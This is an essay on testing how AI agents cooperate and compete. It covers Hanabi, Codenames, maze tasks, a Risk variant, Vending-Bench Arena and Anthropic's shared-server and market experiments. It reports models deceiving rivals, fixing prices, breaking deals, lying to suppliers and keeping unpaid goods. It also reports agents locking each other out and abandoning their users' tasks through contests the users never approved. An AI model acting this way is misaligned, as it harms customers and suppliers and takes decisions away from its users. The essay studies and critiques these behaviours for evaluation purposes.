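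After the main evaluation, the organisers had five leading entries and the baseline play with each other. MegaMind, which had come first in the main evaluation, came last by Elo rating, behind the baseline, and fourth of the six in three rankings based on voting methods. The winning agent looked for common ground while still taking its own expected profit into account. It had ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the main evaluation, depending on how the organisers combined the scores. Some of the change in rankings is therefore noise, but a new set of partners was enough to move MegaMind out of first place.

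Two other teams tried to benefit from the copies of their agents in the resident scenarios. One built an agent that could detect its copies and cooperate with them, and the other built one that changed strategy depending on whether it had found any. They came 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, below the baseline, which came 16th. These attempts matter for safety testing because an agent could be generous to its copies and unhelpful to everyone else. An average over resident and visitor scenarios could hide this, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

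### A common language helps

Language models may have an advantage over Hanabi agents because they can use ordinary language, a convention that nobody had to invent for the game. Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) tested this in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* by pairing different clue-givers and guessers. They used a version of Codenames in which one team tries to find its words in as few turns as possible, and a loss is scored as 25 turns.

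The study compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with programs based on the word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe. Each pair played 100 games. The language-model rows in the table average over the four matched pairs and the twelve mixed ones.

| Clue-giver and guesser | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec with Word2Vec | 6.8 | 0% |
| GloVe with GloVe | 5.2 | 0% |
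| GloVe with Word2Vec | 12.2 | 24% |
| Language models with their own copies | 10.5 | 15% |
| Language models with each other | 10.9 | 17% |

The embedding programs were better with their own copies and slightly worse with unfamiliar partners. For example, they used "Perry" as a clue for both "Mexico" and "berry", which an identical program could interpret but most people couldn't. The language models did almost as well when their partners changed, probably because they had all learned from similar human writing. Private conventions therefore threaten results from language models less than one might expect from the Hanabi scores, at least when the task consists of ordinary words.

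Stephenson and colleagues left out the most unfamiliar pairings, however. They couldn't reliably pair language models with embedding programs, because the programs failed on clues outside their vocabulary. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview once suggested "school", "spell" and "lion" with the clue "Hogwarts", a word that wasn't in any of the programs' vocabularies. The researchers also excluded smaller models that couldn't follow the rules. Both exclusions made sense for a study of Codenames, but a deployed agent can't exclude partners that fail to understand it.

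Opponents affected the results too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave riskier clues than the other three models and had the worst average in the one-team game, where losses were heavily penalized. But in the full game against another team, it had the highest win rate of the four when playing first, at 56.75%. Both members of each team in those games were copies of one model, so the results don't show how a mixed team copes under competitive pressure.

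### Good alone, worse together

Two capable models may not work well together even if they share a language. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely but had to agree on every move. A third model extracted their chosen route from the conversation, so they could describe it in many ways. The researchers checked that route against the maze.

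For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with a complete map and once with both partial maps. Combining the partial maps was itself difficult for about a third of the models, which did much worse with them than with the complete map. But almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone with both partial maps, so the extra difficulty came from working together.

Self-play can overstate how well an agent cooperates, but this is less clear for language models. Hanabi agents develop conventions over millions of games with their copies, while two copies of a language model usually start a conversation without having agreed on anything. In one maze, two copies of Grok 3 gave coordinates in different orders, one with the row first and the other with the column first, the same mistake the scout and runner made. Neither copy noticed at first because the start and finish,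 (1,1) and (5,5), look the same in either order.

Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than their stronger model did with a copy of itself, and the score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 is a complete route. The stronger model tended to imitate its partner's vague style instead of correcting it. Some weaker models scored higher with copies of themselves than with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better with a stronger Gemini model as its partner, but not with GPT-4.1.

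A single opening message from o3, which explained how to number the squares and asked for the missing information, greatly improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without o3. Since o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, it couldn't have given them the answer. Bringing o3 in later helped less. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may open conversations better, but the experiment shows that a poor result can reflect a bad start more than a lasting inability to cooperate. An evaluator should therefore let each agent go first in half the games.

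### When nobody can explain the convention

Sometimes teammates have no time to exchange an opening message. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the models trained on American and Indian rules couldn't discuss which way to pull over. A vision model described a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind, and each driving model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure when the two moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

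The researchers compared this pair only with models that had received no special training. The most useful control would have been to pair each specialised model with a copy of itself. If two American-trained drivers usually cleared the road, and so did two Indian-trained ones, conflicting conventions would clearly be to blame. Without those results, it is possible that the special training simply made both models worse drivers. Hammond and colleagues say that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, where cars have complex sensors and continuous control.

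Agents should be tested with partners from other developers before deployment. An agent that arranges deliveries for a shop will have to deal with agents that its developer didn't build and may never have seen. Even accurate results from tests with copies of itself may not predict how well it will work with those agents. In Hanabi, for example, SAD averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself but about 2 with people, although the agent and the rules were the same. Evaluators should report results for each partner separately, because a good average can hide one partner with whom the agent fails almost every time.

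### Strangers who know the rules

Unfamiliar partners in these tests still play the same game. Both Hanabi players know that they share a score and know what each legal move does. The maze-solvers received the same rules and the same goal. Concordia's characters have different motives, but a game master determines what their actions do and when the game ends. Even the drivers, who had learned different rules, were both trying to let the ambulance through.

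Deployed agents often can't assume this much. The delivery agent may treat an exchange as a firm booking while the courier's agent treats it as a quote. Both could be competent and honest, and playing Hanabi with strangers wouldn't necessarily teach either one to check what the other means. Each agent may also have instructions from its principal that the other can't see, such as a spending limit or an order not to reveal stock levels.

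An evaluator could adapt the maze task to test for this. One agent would be given the usual rule that both must agree before a move, while the other would be told that its partner's silence counts as consent. Neither would know that their instructions differed. Ideally, the agents would notice the mismatch and settle on a rule before moving. The test could count how many moves they make before they do. Repeating it with identical instructions would show how much of any failure came from the different rules rather than the ordinary difficulty of working together.

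## Games in which allies are also rivals

Two Hanabi partners can misunderstand each other, but neither can gain by betraying the other. In games where players choose their own allies and can drop them at any time, an agent also has to decide whom to trust and for how long. Evaluators can then see whether it keeps its promises when breaking them would benefit it, which they can't see in a game with fixed teams.

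### Deals that nobody enforces

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) adapts the board game Risk for language models. Four players fight over 12 territories, most of them grouped into four regions at the corners of the map. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or completely different ones, but they don't know which. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

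Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with one opponent. The two might agree not to attack each other, share information or promise troops, but the rules don't enforce these agreements. A player can also send up to two troops per turn to an opponent's territory. The sender can't use these troops at home, so helping doesn't immediately weaken the sender, but it strengthens someone who may attack later.

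In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, made alliances with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, accepted its support and then turned on it to win. Nobody could retaliate for that last betrayal because the game was over, whereas companies that deal with each other rarely know which deal will be their last.

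To compare models with people, O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and staff from their university, who played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions. The "average AI agent" in the table combines six models of varying strength.

| | Humans | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
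| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

(The paper's introduction says that humans closed 73.5% of their deals, but its results section gives the 83.5% used here.)

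People bargained harder than the AI agents and gave less away. O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable partners, which overstates the result. The difference in reliability between humans and the average AI agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and only the difference with Gemini is statistically significant. The researchers identified deception from each AI agent's private reasoning, which they didn't have for humans, so the study can't show whether people or models lie more.

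Gemini kept more of its agreements than the average agent but also deceived more often. This is possible because a player can keep every explicit promise while lying about its objective. An evaluator who used promise-keeping as a measure of honesty would therefore have overrated Gemini's honesty.

O'Neill and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions, using 162 starting positions. Agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% for unmodified agents, so alliances matter in this game. Instructions to deceive when necessary raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21% to 83%, and the win rate to 32.7%. But agents told to bargain more aggressively won 30.9%, as did agents told to seek more support. The agents told to deceive won only about three more games out of 162 than either of these groups, so the experiment gives little reason to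 think that lying worked better than bargaining aggressively. Lying more also couldn't benefit every agent, since each game has only one winner.

O'Neill and colleagues worry that a harmless-looking game was enough to elicit deception that models would refuse if someone asked for it directly. This is a fair concern about safeguards that only check direct requests. The result is weaker evidence of a tendency to deceive, because the rules put no limits on lying and the prompt describes deals as non-binding. The tool for talking to other players is even named "Collude" in the prompt. Researchers could rename it "Talk" and rerun the games to see how much of the scheming came from the name.

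### Promises that the model didn't make

Fear of retaliation can keep an agent honest in a long game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that fear by using single-round versions of classic games such as the volunteer's dilemma and the diner's dilemma. The researchers told a model what every player, including the model itself, had announced, and the model then chose its action in private. The nine models tested acted differently from what they had announced in an average of 56.6% of scenarios.

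The researchers wrote the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same temptations. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it also makes the announcements less clearly promises by the models. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. It seems at least as likely that a model is more willing to break a commitment it didn't choose. This might also explain why most of the models' reasoning usually didn't acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

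The study is more useful for its breakdown of who gains. If all the players in a volunteer's dilemma have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out and the group will still have enough volunteers. Shi and colleagues count this as "win-win". In the public goods game, every profitable departure from an announcement leaves the group worse off. The 56.6% figure combines both kinds of departure, so it isn't a rate of harmful betrayal, although most of the broken announcements did serve the model's own interests.

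*M3-Bench* (2026), another set of mixed-motive games, scores agents' reasoning and messages as well as their moves. Some models made moves that looked reasonable but didn't fit their reasoning or what they had told other players, which a score based on moves alone would have missed.

### A simulated year of selling drinks

The most closely watched test of this kind began as *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which tested whether single agents could stay coherent over a long job by having them run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that failed, for example because it forgot orders or got stuck in what the paper calls "meltdown" loops.

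Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made the business harder to run. According to its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its location, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The prompt tells the agent that it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

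In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. The arena's prompt also contains a threat to the less profitable agents. The agents are partly allies and partly rivals, since they can all earn more by keeping prices up but compete for the same customers.

Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes a game from July 2026 in which three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

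One cent can be worth a lot. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option. Suppose 100 people a day each buy one bottle at the lowest price, splitting equally between machines that charge the same:

all three charge $2.15: 100 × $0.65 ÷ 3 = $21.67 each per day

Sol alone charges $2.14: 100 × $0.64 = $64.00 for Sol, nothing for the others

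Sol gains about $42 on the first day, if it has enough stock. If the others respond the next day with a price war that pushes all prices down to $1.60, each machine earns $3.33 a day. Sol then earns about $18 a day less than under the agreement, so a three-day war wipes out the gain.

Early in the year, an agent gains from cheating only if the other agents are slow to notice or quick to forgive, but on the last day it always gains. The number of betrayals in a game therefore depends on how the rivals respond and how close the end is, as well as on how trustworthy the agent is.

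In February 2026, Andon Labs also tried a team round with two Claude agents and two agents running GLM-5, a model from a Chinese developer. The agents had to find their teammates, and in more than half the runs they paired up with competitors. This is consistent with guessing, because only one of each agent's three possible partners was its teammate, so random pairing would be wrong two-thirds of the time. The test was small and informal, and it lacked a control in which each agent is told at the start who its teammate is. If agents still chose competitors in that version, they would be doing so by preference rather than because they couldn't identify their teammates.

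### Cartels from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Andon Labs has run the arena with a series of Anthropic's Claude models, so readers can follow one developer's models over time. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, the model raised its own Kit Kat price by 75% (Gay Pages SA, *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). It also congratulated itself on saving money through "refund avoidance". Futurism adds that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation.

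In May, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deception. The model also ran its business badly, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had and often leaving its machine mostly empty. Its conduct may therefore have improved partly because it played worse, since an agent that negotiates poorly gains less from lying.

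When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 also considered whether anyone might use the arena's tool for reporting other agents' unfair behaviour. An agent that refuses to collude because it fears punishment could start colluding when it sees no chance of getting caught.

Fable 5 reversed the trend in June. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it started every price-fixing scheme in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did, though it had joined cartels in earlier games. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

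With only twelve runs per model, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more opportunities to collude. But even after Andon Labs allowed for this, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, which suggests that the volume of email isn't the whole explanation.

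In July, Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The Japanese outlet TechFeed, summarising TechCrunch's report, says Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. In one case, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and didn't mention it for a week, while it and Sol undercut Kimi's prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

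The count of eleven broken agreements means little without the total number each agent made. An agent that breaks 11 out of 40 is a better partner than one that makes two and breaks both. The content of the agreements also matters. Breaking a promise to deliver stock and breaking a price-fixing agreement both hurt the other agent, but the second is good for customers. When Sol undercut its own cartel, it betrayed its partners and ended an illegal scheme. An evaluator should count such broken agreements separately.

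*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, September 2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times over four games, and never took part. The difference is unlikely to be chance. The rivals had also changed, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded, but the refusals are evidence about Opus 5.5 itself as well as its rivals.

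Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This is much stricter than counting every false statement, which some of the hidden-role studies came close to doing.

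The soda lie occurred in a solo run, with no other agents in the market, so rivalry between agents can't explain it. Opus 5.5 may have learned a fairly specific rule against fixing prices rather than a general habit of fair dealing, which might explain the split. A test for collusion alone would have missed the continuing problem.

### Obeying the prompt

The obvious defence of these models is that they formed cartels because they were following instructions, much as a model lies in Mafia because its role requires it. They were prompted to maximise profits, and Gay Pages SA reports that Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it takes.

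Models given similar instructions to "maximise profits" have behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in the solo test, the highest score on the leaderboard in September, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Each model has to decide what the instruction permits, and the differences between models show how each one tends to decide. Those tendencies are at least partly dispositions, even if they appear only under prompts like this one.

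Misconduct didn't reliably increase profits. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its arena games and still finished behind both rivals. In July, Opus 5 broke the most agreements and ended with about $7,000, slightly less than Sol's $7,400, while Kimi K3 made about $3,200. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) says Opus 5 won with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a business alone. A few games can't show that honesty is more profitable, and a model may break a deal because it wrongly expects to profit. But these results make it harder to argue that a competent agent has to cheat to follow its instructions.

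Another problem for the defence is that some models recognised the conduct as wrong. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price-fixing agreement and reasoned that it could pass it off as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. A model that simply obeyed the prompt would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the acts that would be easiest to detect rather than the most harmful ones. Some of the models' reasoning mentioned that the customers weren't real, which may have made misconduct seem more acceptable.

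Changing the prompt would be the most direct way to find out how much is obedience. An evaluator could run the same arena with three sets of instructions:

1. Make as much money as possible, and do whatever it takes.
2. Make as much money as possible within the law and the company's policies.
3. Run the business well on behalf of its owner.

A model that forms cartels only under the first prompt is treating "whatever it takes" as permission. One that also forms them under the third, which doesn't ask it to put profit above everything else, has a stronger tendency to collude. Cartels under the second prompt would be the most worrying result, since the model would be breaking an explicit instruction as well as the law. The rivals should be the same in every version and follow a script that offers a cartel at fixed times, so that the model always has the same opportunities to collude.

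Even if the model was obeying its prompt, the behaviour wouldn't be safe. Business owners are likely to write prompts like the first one, and few will think to forbid price-fixing or lying to suppliers. An employee who formed a cartel couldn't excuse it by saying the boss had asked for higher profits. However, a model may not behave in a real business as it does in the arena, just as people who would never cheat a customer can be ruthless in a board game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) likewise cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business.

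### The people who aren't playing

The arena includes customers and suppliers, whom fixed-team games leave out. An agent can profit by treating them badly, and its score counts the profit but not the harm. To see how much harm the score can miss, suppose that 80 of 100 customers would pay up to $3 for a drink and the other 20 would pay up to $2. The agents buy drinks for their machines at $1.50 each, and a customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price they pay.

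| | Competition at $1.60 | Cartel at $2.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks sold | 100 | 80 |
| Profit of all the machines | $10 | $52 |
| Customers' total gain | $120 | $68 |
| Total | $130 | $120 |

The cartel adds $42 to the agents' bank balances and leaves customers $52 worse off. The $10 difference is lost because 20 people go without a drink they would have bought at the lower price.

Suppliers lose out in other ways. In the September games, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had received but never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, which turned a single dishonest decision into a standing policy. It also refused most requests for refunds. Alongside profit, an evaluator could use the simulation's records to report the dollar value of overcharges from cartels, refunds wrongly refused, goods kept without payment, and discounts won with invented quotes.

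These customers and suppliers are simulated, so the results depend on how realistic they are. If customers keep buying as before after being refused a refund, refusing is more attractive in the simulation than it is for a shop that depends on its reputation. If customers do leave, an agent that pays refunds may only be protecting its sales. Repeating the test with one-time customers would help show whether the agent is protecting its sales or being fair, because it would have no commercial reason to treat them fairly.

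Agents may also look beyond the market for ways to make money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and the options that offered a way out of their losses were often harmful, such as dark web activities. Vending-Bench also ends a run early if an agent can't pay its fees for more than ten days, so an evaluator could compare how the same model treats suppliers when it has enough money and when it is close to failing.

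Even a test with real customers may not fully show how agents treat them. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI agents compete for profit by running real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. These protections are sensible when real people are involved, but they also remove some of the choices that could show how an agent treats customers. Ranking by profit was also flawed here, because the agent that did the least business won.

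### Arena tests in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has made some use of multi-agent tests in its cards. The Opus 4.6 card reported that the model was more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive other participants when instructed to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly in one test. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, included findings from Andon Labs' arena.

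Opus 5's behaviour in the arena seemed to conflict with its developer's assessment. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported at the model's release in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Days later, Andon Labs published its account of the broken agreements and invented quotes. TechFeed attributes the difference to the methods, because Anthropic relied on standard audit scenarios.

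Both findings could be accurate. Suppose a model deceives someone in 1% of ordinary situations and 60% of competitive negotiations. If one audit scenario in a hundred is a competitive negotiation, its overall rate is about 1.6%. A second model that deceives in 2% of situations of both kinds would look worse on average, but would be far safer to put in charge of buying stock. A card that gave separate rates for competitive settings would let a company see this before choosing a model. The card would also need to give the prompt and name the rival models, because an agent that never forms a cartel may have been tested only with models that wouldn't join one.

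## Experiments in shared workplaces and markets

Agents in a vending-machine arena have no teams, but they know they have rivals and how the software keeps score. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments that are even less like games, in which agents share a server, a codebase or a market. In the best-known experiment, the agents don't know at first that anyone else is there.

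### Three agents and one server

Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). Each agent had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

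The agents soon found that someone was undoing their work. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began shutting down each other's programs, disabling each other's accounts and disguising their own software so that nobody would remove it.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a truce, all three agents agreed to a solution, such as standing down. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a passive ending, all but one gave up. The remaining runs were still unsettled when time ran out.

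Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours, either by truce or by force.

The 98% figure does not show how the agents reached a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, but a company might object to the lockout even if it lasted only a few minutes. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

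In hide-and-seek, an agent that spoils your plan is an opponent, and the software labels it as one. The agents here had to work out who the others were, and they mistook agents with equally legitimate instructions for saboteurs. They also had no list of legal moves, and their administrator powers let them remove another player from the game, which no Codenames team can do. No agent could win permanently, because a rival could always replace the finished backend.

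All three users would presumably prefer a working backend in the wrong language to one that keeps breaking, so the fighting is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. A game with fixed teams can't produce this kind of conflict.

Anthropic set up the clash deliberately, in a test inspired by behaviour it had seen in real deployment. The results therefore measure how often agents make peace after a clash, not how often they clash. They also come from copies of one model, which may find it easy to agree with each other. A truce needs all three agents, so if each Mythos 5 agent independently accepts one 99.3% of the time, three of them succeed in 98% of runs. If one is replaced by an agent that accepts 30% of the time, the rate falls to about 30%, so mixed groups would be a much harder test.

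It would also help to tell each agent at the start that two colleagues have different instructions. If the older models then stopped fighting, their main problem would be misreading the situation. If they fought anyway, they would be putting their instructions above nearly everything else.

### Making peace without asking the users

Many of the truces look like good behaviour. The agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict, apologised and asked for a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they settled the conflict themselves by agreeing to a contest in which the language whose version performed best would take over the backend. The Rust agent won, and the other two gave up the task their users had set them.

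The contest had some merit because it ended the damage, it used a criterion everyone could check, and the losers kept their word although nothing forced them to. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena often did worse.

But the users hadn't agreed to it. A user may have asked for Go because their staff know it, which a speed test doesn't measure. The contest may also have been unfair as a test of speed, because the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, summarises the problem in its title.

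A team game can't test for this because its agents have no principals with reasons of their own. Conceding a winnable match is just bad play, but an agent that concedes its user's project has made a decision that may belong to the user. Evaluators should count truces where the agents stop and ask a person separately from truces the agents decide on themselves. They could also tell one agent a good reason for its user's choice of language and check whether it mentions the reason before agreeing to a contest.

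Training agents to hold on to their instructions isn't a complete solution. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want agents to keep their assigned goal when other agents try to recruit them to another, but that overeager agents may take extreme action to reach it. The older models in Anthropic's test were overeager in this way, and the losers of the contest may have been slightly too willing to abandon their assigned goal.

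### Sellers who match prices

In Anthropic's market experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, which cost each 10 wholesale. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One remarked in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

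The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. The matched prices are harder to interpret, because sellers in a fully competitive market also end up charging the same price. An evaluator needs to know how far that price is above cost and what happens to a seller who undercuts it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that even high prices don't show that sellers are enforcing a cartel. To enforce one, they must respond to undercutting by lowering their own prices enough to make the undercutting unprofitable. A simple test would be to force one seller to cut its price for a round and watch how the others respond.

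Pilot experiments in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) show that high prices can be misleading evidence of collusion. In one market with two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. New agents that replaced a seller started above $1.93, near the price ceiling they had been shown. That was too high even for a cartel, so they had probably misjudged the market.

In another pilot, after five sellers had settled on a single price, the researchers erased the sellers' memories and chat. The sellers then read the public trade record and kept the same price for another ten hours. This closely resembles Anthropic's result with the listings board. But each seller could sell only one lot an hour and there were as many buyers as sellers, so undercutting would have gained nothing, and the price could have stayed the same without any agreement.

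Anthropic's sellers also had the same costs, the same goal and the same underlying model, which probably made it easier to collude. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when sellers differ. Their theory starts from a seller's choice between keeping a high price and undercutting it, knowing that the rival will respond with competitive prices from then on. Suppose a seller earns 10 a day while both keep prices high, 16 on the day it undercuts and 6 a day afterwards. If it values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

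10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.6

A seller that cares less than this about future profits will undercut its rivals, and a patient rival that expects to be undercut has less reason to keep its own price high. Keppo and colleagues tested the idea with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, which they made patient or impatient by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

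| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers with the same data | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in goals and data weakened collusion, but differences in model size hardly mattered because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. A market with many agents that differ in goals or data may therefore be safer than Anthropic's results suggest. But a private channel might reduce the effect of these differences, since sellers who can talk don't have to infer each other's intentions from prices.

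In a fixed-team game, the designer assigns the teams, but Anthropic's sellers started as rivals and formed a team themselves, as the cartel members in Vending-Bench Arena did. Their gain came from buyers, who had no part in the negotiations.

### Copies that choose alike

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes, respectively. Few were accepted into the main version, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. A benchmark that counted accepted changes would therefore have given agents credit for teamwork when they were mostly avoiding each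 other's files.

In an early version of this experiment, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

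That last result is a little surprising, because similarity could have helped the agents cooperate. If copies always choose alike, either all cooperate or all defect, and they do better if all cooperate. Agents that recognised this would have had a good reason to keep cooperating, but the similarity of these agents led them to defect at the same time.

Similar agents can also overload resources they share. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

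The average number of mistakes can hide this risk. Suppose a company runs ten agents, each of which makes a serious mistake on 5% of days, and the company can cope with up to three mistakes in a day. If the agents fail independently, four or more fail on the same day about 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, all ten fail on 5% of days, which is about fifty times as often, even though the average number of mistakes per day is the same.

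Games between copies of the same agent can hide a weakness they all share. Both teams might fail to exploit it, and each would still win about half its matches. In a workplace, the mistakes caused by that weakness add up. Players in a tournament with agents from many developers are more nearly independent, but the tournament doesn't show what happens when a thousand customers deploy the winner.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. That seems right, but agents with different users may still read the same popular website or work in the same codebase. Anderson worries, partly because of the incidents of summer 2026, that something in a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family.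 Otherwise the monitor may have the same blind spot as the agents.

### Knowing something that the others don't

In what psychologists call a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone in a group knows point to the wrong answer, and the right answer depends on facts that only individual members know. Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each person sees Ann ahead by three to one, but together they know four good things about Ben and only three about Ann.

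Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed choices in areas such as hiring, investment and property, then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in sharing and using the information.

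Whether the lower scores are worse than guessing depends on how a group guesses. If a majority means at least three votes out of four, agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, because many votes would be tied. A group that decided by a single coin toss would be right half the time. The weakest groups did worse than both, so the shared facts seem to have misled them.

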